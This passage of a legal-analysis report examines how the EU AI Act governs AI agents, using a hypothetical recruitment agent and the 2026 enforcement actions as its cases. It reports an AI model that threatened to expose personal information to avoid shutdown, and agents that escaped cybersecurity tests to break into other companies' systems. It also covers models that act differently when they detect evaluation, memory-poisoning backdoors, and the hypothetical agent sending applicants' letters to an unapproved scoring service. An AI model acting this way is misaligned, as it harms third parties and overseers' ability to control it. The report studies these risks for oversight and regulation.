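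The recruitment task has the same problem. There are 658,008 ways to choose five people from 40, and if the 40 are equally good, no answer key can identify the right five. Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act's requirement for consistent performance doesn't help much, because in practice people measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

This criticism is right about the whole task, but it applies less to the parts. Recruiters can label which of the 200 applicants meet the formal requirements, and the vendor can compare the agent's 40 with theirs. The vendor can also submit the same applications in a different order, or under different names, and see whether the shortlist changes. These tests could expose an arbitrary or discriminatory choice, although they wouldn't identify the five best applicants. But the results apply only to the agent that the vendor tested,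 so an employer can learn very little from them once an outside company's scores decide the ranking.

Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness fits agents best, because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions and doesn't require a single correct answer. But they object that the Act treats it narrowly, mostly as resilience to technical faults, which backups and fail-safe plans are meant to provide. For systems that keep learning, the Act also addresses biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. It largely leaves out agents that change their objectives or reach a goal by means nobody wanted.

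In the recruitment example, there was no fault for a backup to handle. The scoring service returned all 40 scores within seven seconds, and the script ran without an error.

Their article also describes a more extreme case, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a simulated office and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model found emails saying that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. It was pursuing its goal quite competently, so a test for technical faults would have missed the problem.

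Article 15(4) allows a somewhat broader reading, since it mentions errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that these errors may include failures among several agents. Using a working psychometric service is harder to describe as an error, at least until someone has decided that the agent shouldn't have used it.

### Stopping an agent that has already acted

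Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it runs. Among other things, the overseer must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that automatic shutdowns and rollbacks work for agents. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger a shutdown, which is difficult when the agent does something new. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one.

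The log of the recruitment run supports part of this. The agent found the scoring service at 09:02:44 and sent the letters at 09:02:51. Somebody watching the screen would have had seven seconds to notice, understand and press the stop button. Pressing it at 09:10 wouldn't have brought the letters back. But the rejections went out only after HR-27 approved them at 09:41, so a stop at 09:10 would still have prevented the harm that mattered most to applicant 117.

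Nannini and colleagues largely accept the problem and propose an engineering solution. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, they say the software should ask for confirmation first, because a later review isn't enough. They stress that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so harmless actions can go ahead without approval.

They also argue for keeping these controls outside the model, because a prompt that forbids it from evading oversight might fail. The model may have learned evasion from examples in its training text, or from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that happened to reward it.

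The engineering view is more convincing on this point because a confirmation step doesn't depend on fast human reactions or on the model's cooperation. But Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring the level of human oversight to vary with the risk of each individual action, and they say that no existing system for controlling agents at runtime does this. Their solution also works partly by making the toolset less open. A vendor that blocks every untested service can assess its agent, but customers may have wanted the agent because it could find new services.

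Employers might not use the controls, but as deployers they must follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions say that approval must stay on, an employer that turns it off is breaking that duty. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that providers must design oversight measures but deployers don't have to implement them. The provider would still do better to make approval impossible to turn off.

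### Where the standards stand

Harmonised standards could give the vendor more detail on what a good assessment looks like. In July 2026 the main standards were still in development, except for EN 18286 on quality management, which was finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists drafts on risk management, human oversight, transparency, cybersecurity, bias and data quality, along with a framework for conformity assessment. It has no separate entry for accuracy and robustness. An earlier draft numbered 18229-2 covered them, but that number is now used for the draft on transparency.

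The finished standard concerns the provider's organisation more than its product. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that quality here means compliance with the whole Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider using the standard must identify every requirement that applies to each system and choose how to meet it. The recruitment vendor would therefore need a method for testing its agent, but the standard does not supply one.

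CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for public enquiry in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The vendor would have to decide how often its agent may call an unsuitable tool. The draft also says that foreseeable misuse can be unintentional, which is useful here because HR-27 did not intend to commission a personality test.

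Little is publicly known about how the drafts treat agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the risk-management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and that the cybersecurity draft uses the email agent with read-only access as an example. But they worked from confidential drafts of January 2026, and in much of their account they infer from the Act's requirements what a standard would have to contain. Their inferences are reasonable, but the final wording could still differ.

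ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act because it isn't a European harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. Some vendors may still hope to rely on it because auditors can already certify companies against it.

According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in content, because it deals with risks to the organisation itself, while the Act deals with risks to people outside it. A recruitment vendor could manage its legal and financial risks very well under the standard and still treat applicants badly. The certificate may be useful evidence of good management, but the vendor would still have to show that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15.

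### Missing test methods

Even finished standards would need test methods to refer to. The supporting standards that Nannini and colleagues list include one for language systems, one for computer vision, and one for tasks such as classification and recommendation. A vendor could use the last one to test a ranking. None is specifically for an agent that chooses its own tools over many steps.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found almost no validated methods for evaluating how groups of agents behave. They say even tests of a language model on a single task have known weaknesses, including benchmarks that don't resemble real work and heavy reliance on other language models as judges. Tools make this worse because their outputs can change from day to day, so another tester may not be able to repeat the result. Companies also publish little. The same paper cites a 2025 index of 30 agent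 products in which fewer than 10% of developers reported an outside safety evaluation.

For the recruitment agent, at least four methods are missing or immature:

- a way to measure how well an agent chooses among unfamiliar tools
- a way to judge the steps it took as well as the final shortlist
- a way to repeat a test after an outside service has changed
- an agreed measure of whether it stops and asks when it should

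The vendor could begin on the first by itself, by filling a test directory with invented services, some suitable and some not, and counting how often the agent calls the wrong ones. If the agent sent cover letters to a fake psychometric service in 30 of 1,000 runs, the vendor would know before the sale that it had a problem, even if it had never heard of the real service. The test examines how the agent chooses tools, which the vendor can observe in advance.

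The result might still be too favourable. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, and that agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring. An invented directory would therefore have to be realistic enough for the agent to treat it as real. If the test result were 3%, the vendor would have to decide whether that was acceptable, because the draft risk management standard lets the provider set the threshold.

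## When does a new tool or behaviour require a new assessment?

The vendor's conformity assessment describes an agent with three tools. On the morning of 14 February 2028, one customer's copy of the agent used a fourth tool and wrote a program. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If these events count as one, the vendor's assessment no longer covers the agent that chose the shortlist.

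### The conditions in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by three conditions:

- The system changes after it goes on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

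Using the scoring service probably affected compliance, because the vendor's accuracy tests don't cover a ranking built on another company's scores. But the purpose probably stayed the same, since the agent was still selecting applicants.

The definition does not specify how large an effect must be or require it to be a bad one. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page has looser wording. A change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and the examples given are a new operating system or software architecture. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it.

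The vendor could predict that the agent would find new tools but not which ones, so whether it foresaw the change depends on how specific foresight has to be. If a general prediction were enough, a vendor could escape reassessment by noticing a danger and doing nothing about it. The definition refers to what the provider foresaw or planned "in the initial conformity assessment", which suggests that the provider must have examined the change there, and this vendor did not.

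It is less obvious that the system changed at all. The model, the vendor's code and the settings were the same on 15 February as on the 13th. The vendor could argue that its agent had always been able to call anything in the directory, and that on the 14th it did so. That argument is reasonable for a single call, but it is much weaker if the agent saved the scoring service to its list of tools or kept the ranking script for the next vacancy, because it would then start the next search with a different set of tools.

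If all the conditions hold, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current customer just keeps using the system. The agent took 36 seconds to go from finding the scoring service to running its script, and nobody can carry out an assessment in that time. The vendor would have to block the new tool, or discover the change later and stop the agent. If the vendor had 500 customers and each customer's copy found two new tools a month, the vendor would have 1,000 possible modifications to examine every month.

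### Changes that the provider determined in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after the sale. In the European Commission's copy of the text, a change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe the technical means that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

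A change that the provider foresaw already falls outside the definition, but the exception uses the stricter word "pre-determined". The most sensible reading of the two together is that the provider of a learning system must set limits on what the system may become, rather than merely predict that it will change.

A court could decide either way on whether an agent that picks up tools continues to learn. Recital 128 puts "learn" in quotation marks and explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that switches from comparing CVs to buying personality scores has arguably done that. However, the drafters more likely had in mind a model that retrains on new data.

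### The Blue Guide

The Act took the idea of substantial modification from older product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules last revised in 2022, sets out when a modified product counts as a new one. As Schnurr summarises the test, three things must all be true:

- The modification alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
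- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The guide has a parallel test for software and allows companies to treat updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The EU's Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition legally binding from January 2027.

The Blue Guide's test is narrower than the one in Article 3(23), under which a change of purpose can count as substantial even if risk doesn't increase. Under the guide, a company also needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. That would help a vendor whose agent had found another calendar, but it wouldn't help much with the scoring service, which influenced the whole ranking.

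Nannini and colleagues consider the mismatch between the Blue Guide's software test and adaptive agents the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The test was designed for patches and firmware updates, which happen at a particular moment, whereas an agent may change continuously. They also find it unclear whether a product has been made available again when the same installed copy starts behaving differently. The AI Act largely removes this second problem, since Article 43(4) applies whether or not the provider distributes the modified system further.

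The rest of the criticism holds for Article 3(23), the exception and the Blue Guide, which all rely on somebody making a change at a known moment, so that the product can be compared before and after. An ordinary update has an author, a version number and a release date. The call to the scoring service happened at a known time, 09:02:51, but it had no author, which is why it is so hard to decide who would become the provider. An agent that remembers past shortlists might, as its memories build up, give a little more weight each month to the tone of a cover letter, and that change would have neither an author nor a date.

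### Anticipated behaviour, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after the sale, with different legal consequences.

*Anticipated adaptation* is not a substantial modification, as long as the provider has foreseen, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks. It includes choosing a tool from a documented catalogue, adjusting to information within a session, and looking up documents before answering. None of these changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

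In *continued learning*, the agent updates its weights using data from its deployment, such as its conversations with users. This may count as a substantial modification. The provider should document whether the system is meant to keep learning, whether this changes the copy the customer already has, and how human corrections affect the learning.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest case. The agent may find uses for tools that its provider didn't anticipate, build up memory that changes how it works, combine tools to do things outside its documented uses, or develop ways around human oversight. Despite its name, this category includes a single unexpected tool call as well as slow change.

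An agent that shortlists job candidates might follow its tested procedure, learn a new one or buy personality scores. The law firm Bristows points out that all three may look identical from the outside. The employer sees a shortlist of five names in each case.

The table applies the three categories to the recruitment agent. The last two events are additions to the story.

| Event | Kind of change | New assessment? |
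|---|---|---|
| Agent tries Wednesday because Tuesday is full | Anticipated | No |
| Employer connects its personnel database | None of the three, because a person changed a setting | Not if the vendor assessed such connections |
| Agent searches the tool directory | Could have been anticipated, but the vendor never tested it | Probably not for the search alone |
| Agent sends 40 letters to the scoring service | Drift through a new tool | Probably, if a single call counts as a change |
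| Agent writes and runs the ranking script | Drift through a new combination | Probably, on the same condition |
| Agent starts a sub-agent | Anticipated if the vendor assessed it, otherwise drift | Depends on what the sub-agent can do |
| Agent passes work to another company's agent | Drift through a new tool | Probably, if that agent influences the shortlist |
| Agent saves the service and the script for the next vacancy | Drift through memory | Very likely |
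| HR-27 asks who deserves promotion, and the agent ranks the staff | Drift through widened scope | Very likely, because promotion is a separate use in Annex III |

The table doesn't include continued learning because the model's weights never changed. If the vendor retrained the agent every month on which applicants the employer hired, that would be continued learning. The vendor could probably use the exception in Article 43(4) if it had described the retraining beforehand and set limits on the results.

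Sub-agents add a complication, according to Bristows, because a group of agents may be one AI system or several, depending on whether a company sells the members separately or uses them only as internal parts. The vendor has to settle this before it can know how many assessments it needs.

### Whether a provider may sell an agent with untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

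1. The provider must show in the conformity assessment that the agent meets the high-risk requirements.
2. The assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, and supports the agent's compliance only while the agent stays within it.
3. If the provider can't detect drift, it can't know whether the agent has left that range.
4. It therefore can't show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and it can't carry out the monitoring that the Act requires after the sale.
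5. A provider that can't show compliance may not put the agent on the market.

The argument is strongest on logging, because an agent whose changes leave no record fails Article 12 before it has drifted at all.

The argument is weaker for accuracy, because an agent can remain accurate even if its provider can't prove it. The provider may still be found non-compliant under product law, since it bears the burden of showing compliance. Monitoring after the sale is a separate duty that a conformity assessment doesn't cover, so a bad monitoring plan is a breach but doesn't by itself invalidate the assessment.

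Nannini and colleagues go further in a footnote. To meet the requirements, they say, the provider's software must send every proposed action to a defined level of oversight, and must record whom it notified, what that person decided and why. They infer this demanding standard from the Act, which requires effective oversight but doesn't mention a record of human authority for each action. If they are right, no provider could currently sell a high-risk group of agents whose behaviour drifts, however good its logs were, because there are no validated methods for evaluating groups of agents.

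They call the requirements "already binding" and describe their conclusion as the current legal position. Both claims were premature even in April 2026, because the high-risk duties were not due to start until August. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that the requirements bind systems marketed after the applicable dates. The European Union has since postponed those duties, so the high-risk rules don't yet stop anyone from selling a recruitment agent that nobody can trace.

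Such an agent might escape the rules even after they start to apply in December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which a recital to the original Act equates with a substantial modification. To end the exemption, an authority would have to show that the agent had changed. Poor records would make that harder and could therefore prolong the exemption.

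### Ordinary updates

Drift isn't the only source of doubt. Schnurr is more worried that ordinary maintenance will trigger reassessments, and goes through four variants of the retailer that bought a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In each variant, one thing changes:

- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
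- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

Schnurr leaves all four cases open because the answer depends on what the vendor covered in its first assessment, but the text of Article 3(23) favours one answer in some of them. If the vendor assessed the system for entry-level shop jobs and the retailer uses it to choose a finance director, the assessed purpose has changed, although both uses are recruitment. The vendor probably foresaw adjustments, since it provided a settings page, but it should have tested the range that the page allows. Of the four, a new model is the most likely to need a new assessment if the vendor hadn't planned for it. This case will be common for agents because their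 makers replace models often.

It can be unclear whether even testing a new version requires a new assessment. Software companies often send some users to the new version and compare the results with the old one. Schnurr notes that for a high-risk system this could count as development work or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment would trigger the rules on modification.

Schnurr's hospital example is closer to the recruitment agent. Four AI systems from different vendors work in sequence:

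- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward, and uses A's rating to set its alarm thresholds.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's output.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But A now gives high-risk scores to a different group of patients, and B and C may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. C may then miss a deteriorating patient even though C itself has not changed.

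The scoring service could do the same to the recruitment agent. Suppose the agent's script adds years of experience to a score out of 100, and the scoring company moves to a scale of 200. Experience now counts for half as much. The agent's tools, memory and code are unchanged, so a vendor that checked only its own software would miss the change. Article 3(23) concerns a change to "an AI system", and it is unclear whether a change to another company's service counts as a change to the vendor's system.

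### How broad the first assessment can be

A vendor can reduce all these doubts by foreseeing more. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice: the broader the first assessment, the fewer later changes will fall outside it, and the vendor thereby decides in advance how the burden of reassessment falls on the companies involved. For an agent with an open-ended toolset, this choice could decide almost everything. Compare three ways in which the recruitment vendor might describe the tools it foresees:

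- calendar services A, B and C
- any calendar service that receives only names, email addresses and times
- any tool that helps with the task

The vendor can test the three named services, and for the second description it can test the rule that limits what its software sends. "Any tool that helps with the task" excludes nothing, since the agent chooses tools because they seem helpful. If the documentation used that description, the vendor could claim to have foreseen the scoring service and any tool the agent finds later, so no tool would ever require a new assessment.

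Nannini and colleagues would reject that claim, since they count a behaviour as anticipated only if the provider also tested it and assessed its risks. Schnurr likewise says that a learning system must stay within the limits set in its risk assessment. Neither gives a test for how broad those limits may be. A workable test might require the vendor to name a plausible tool outside its range, show that the software refuses it, and explain why the software would remain compliant with every tool inside the range. The calendar description could pass, but the description of helpful tools would fail because the vendor could not name a plausible tool that it excludes.

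A broad range should cost more to assess, because the vendor has to show compliance for everything inside it. But recruitment vendors assess themselves, so no outsider checks before the sale whether the evidence covers everything the vendor claims. A careless vendor can describe a broad range and test little of it, and an authority may discover this only when it investigates a complaint.

### Snapshots and thresholds

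Even a well-chosen range is useful only if the provider can tell when its agent has left it. Nannini and colleagues say that, at minimum, the provider should save versioned snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and permission rules at set intervals, and compare the agent's behaviour with measurements from the conformity assessment. Software should raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold, and the provider should then follow a documented procedure to decide whether the change meets the definition in Article 3(23). Without such records, they argue, a provider can't separate real drift from ordinary variation. Bristows recommends nearly the same method and treats the conformity assessment as a fixed baseline, so that the provider can date and measure every later change.

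Comparing snapshots makes a new tool fairly easy to catch. If the agent has three tools in one snapshot and four in the next, somebody can ask about the fourth. But with snapshots on Sunday 13 and Sunday 20 February, a tool that the agent used once on Monday 14 and never saved would appear in neither, so the vendor also needs the log of tool calls.

Detecting gradual change requires statistics. Suppose that the agent called an unsuitable tool in 3% of runs in tests before the sale, and that one employer's copy later does so in 5 of 100 runs. If the true rate were still 3%, chance would produce 5 or more such runs about 18% of the time. With 50 in 1,000 runs the rate is the same 5%, but chance would produce a result at least that high less than 0.1% of the time.

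Few employers fill 1,000 vacancies a year, so the vendor would have to pool data from many customers. But one copy that has drifted badly can go unnoticed in an average of 500.

There is little direct evidence that drift can be measured. Nannini and colleagues cite one study, by Rath, which proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents built on language models and distinguishes semantic, coordination and behavioural drift. They say the study shows that drift is measurable but doesn't follow a straight line, and that current monitoring isn't designed to detect it. A vendor that checks an agent in March and June therefore can't assume that its performance in May fell between the two results.

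They also cite Kim and colleagues' survey of attacks, which describes agents whose memory an attacker has poisoned. These agents behave differently only under particular conditions, so monitoring could show them as stable until those conditions arise.

An index also measures how much an agent has changed, which does not determine whether the change matters legally. An agent that starts using a better calendar may score as having changed a great deal with no effect on its compliance, while a slight shift in how it judges career breaks could barely move the index and still amount to discrimination. The vendor can use thresholds to decide when to review the agent, but a person still has to judge whether the change is substantial.

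### The missing guidelines

The European Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, and its list of work for 2026, which EOC reproduces, also included them. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published even a draft, although it has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification and on reporting serious incidents.

Schnurr suggests what the guidelines should contain. They would start with criteria for when a change affects compliance:

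- a new function that creates new or greater risks
- a significant change in how well the system does its job
- a significant change in other qualities, such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret its output

Where feasible, Schnurr would add measurable thresholds to these. Schnurr would also have the guidelines sort changes into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation's arrangements for oversight and responsibility. New external tools and the software that turns a model into an agent belong to the system layer. The guidelines would include a flowchart and list examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical devices does for software.

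The criteria seem more useful than the layers for agents, because a vendor can ask whether the scoring service created new risks without first deciding who added it or which part of the system changed.

Schnurr also recommends borrowing from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose definition of substantial modification has the same structure as Article 3(23). In draft guidance on that law, the European Commission asks whether a software update introduces new ways to attack a product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. It gives examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that don't. The Commission has also announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

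The draft's questions would cover sending applicants' letters to an unknown company quite well, because the letters could then leak from that company too. They wouldn't cover the unfair ranking, since it isn't a security risk. Schnurr accepts this limit and recommends the draft for its method, not its thresholds.

Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The AI Office could still require periodic checks on whether small updates add up to a substantial modification. If each monthly update lowered accuracy for older applicants by one percentage point, each drop might go unnoticed, but a yearly check would reveal a 12-point loss. Schnurr warns that such checks would add to providers' costs.

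The same check would work better for drift than anything in Article 3(23), because it compares the agent with its original assessment and doesn't depend on finding when the agent changed. A yearly check would still come far too late for applicant 117, so it could only supplement the controls on individual tool calls.

The underlying concept may also change. The AI Act took it from the product-safety framework, which is under review for a planned European Product Act, and Schnurr advises the AI Office to keep its guidance adjustable.

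## What do the rules for general-purpose models add, and can regulators enforce them?

The duties to log, assess and reassess apply only to high-risk agents, and they haven't taken effect yet. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They apply to the model inside an agent, whether the agent ranks job applicants or summarises meetings. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

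### What model providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for the authorities and downstream providers, the companies that build systems on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The recruitment vendor needs the documentation to assess an agent built on the model, but can't expect it to cover a scoring service that neither company has heard of.

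Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because such models may carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

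The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer, based on criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and such factors "can be decisive", according to the Commission's help-desk entry on agents. So a fairly small model could fall under the strictest rules because it is unusually good at working alone with tools.

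This is the closest the Act comes to regulating toolsets directly. It is still a test of the model, and a customer can connect the model to many more tools after the Commission has assessed it. The Commission would presumably judge how well the model uses tools in general, since it can't know what every customer will connect.

### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

The Act describes the extra duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent company that didn't sign (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

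The help-desk entry points to several passages on agents in the Code's safety chapter. When identifying systemic risks, signatories must consider whether the model can act autonomously and plan far ahead, what tools it has, and how closely people oversee it. Their tests should give the model tools and surrounding software similar to those it will have in use, because testing the model alone could miss what an agent built on it can do. The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify which model is acting.

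The Code also requires signatories to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

All this is more specific about agents than anything in the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly find that the Act contains little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive precautions against it. They also warn that the discretion left to providers could weaken the limits on agents. For example, a signatory largely decides for itself which tools make a test realistic.

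### Where the model rules stop

The duties apply to the company that makes the model. The recruitment vendor is a different company, and its extra training was far below the threshold that would make it a model provider. The vendor can leave the tool directory and code execution switched on without asking the model company or the AI Office.

The psychometric test is also unlikely to be a systemic risk. Threats to fundamental rights are on the Commission's list, but harm involving 40 cover letters is not large-scale. The case for systemic risk would be stronger if thousands of recruitment agents ran on the same model and all favoured the same style of letter.

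A model company could still help, for instance by training its model to ask before sending personal data to an unfamiliar service, but the Act doesn't clearly require this. If the company's documentation isn't detailed enough, the vendor can complain through a channel the AI Office has opened for downstream providers.

### The AI Office's powers

Christoph describes three powers over model providers, in rising order of severity:

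- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of pursuing the case.

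The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1%. The 1% figure seems to come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies.

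### The testing incidents of 2026

In all the incidents below, agents reached external systems while their makers were training or testing them. The incidents are a severe test of the rules for general-purpose models, but they show only rather indirectly how the Act treats ordinary agents that customers have bought.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act required OpenAI to assess and reduce risks of this kind. It also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

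OpenAI did report the break-in, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published first and reported afterwards.

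The AI Office could not compel companies to act until its powers began on 2 August. Two days earlier, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

#### OpenAI and RubyGems

An earlier incident became public only in September, when independent security researchers described it. In May, OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems, an online library of software packages. The site stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information. It said it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for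 security flaws to exploit.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv adds that OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is less certain than "failed to report" suggests. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, limits serious incidents to those that lead to one of these results:

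- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A four-day freeze on new accounts doesn't obviously fit any of them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The definition also refers to an AI *system* malfunctioning, although Article 55 puts the duty on makers of *models*. Such a high threshold suits agents poorly, because a small escape that does no lasting damage may be the best warning of a bigger one.

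The duty to report already existed in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A fine for conduct before that date would be hard to defend, unless the Commission treated the missing report as a breach that continued after it.

#### Google and Gemini

On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model treated those systems as in scope for the test. If the model had systemic risk and the Act applied during testing, Google had the same duties as OpenAI to assess the risk and report serious incidents.

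Google made the incident public, but it is unclear whether the company sent the AI Office a formal report. According to press accounts, the later requests about specific incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has publicly explained why Google's case should be different.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

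Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One security question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). For an agent, the answer depends largely on its tools and permissions.

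The Commission then took a sharper tone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the summer's break-ins, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

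*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was pressing both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office had asked many questions but not publicly found anyone in breach.

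That isn't unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the powers reach models still in testing

Any proceedings will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for such work before their release.

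Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also says it is a stretch to claim a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays these remarks from Euronews.

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

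The official's version is sensible policy but hard to find in the text. The Act applies to models that a company places on the market, and a break-in that affects the market is a different thing. (The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials, not escapes.)

The lifecycle version has better support. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and a duty to assess risks would make little sense if it began only on the day of sale. When a company releases a model, the AI Office can reasonably ask what went wrong in testing and what the company did about it. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach works only for models that are released, and a company could use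 its most capable agent internally for years without releasing it.

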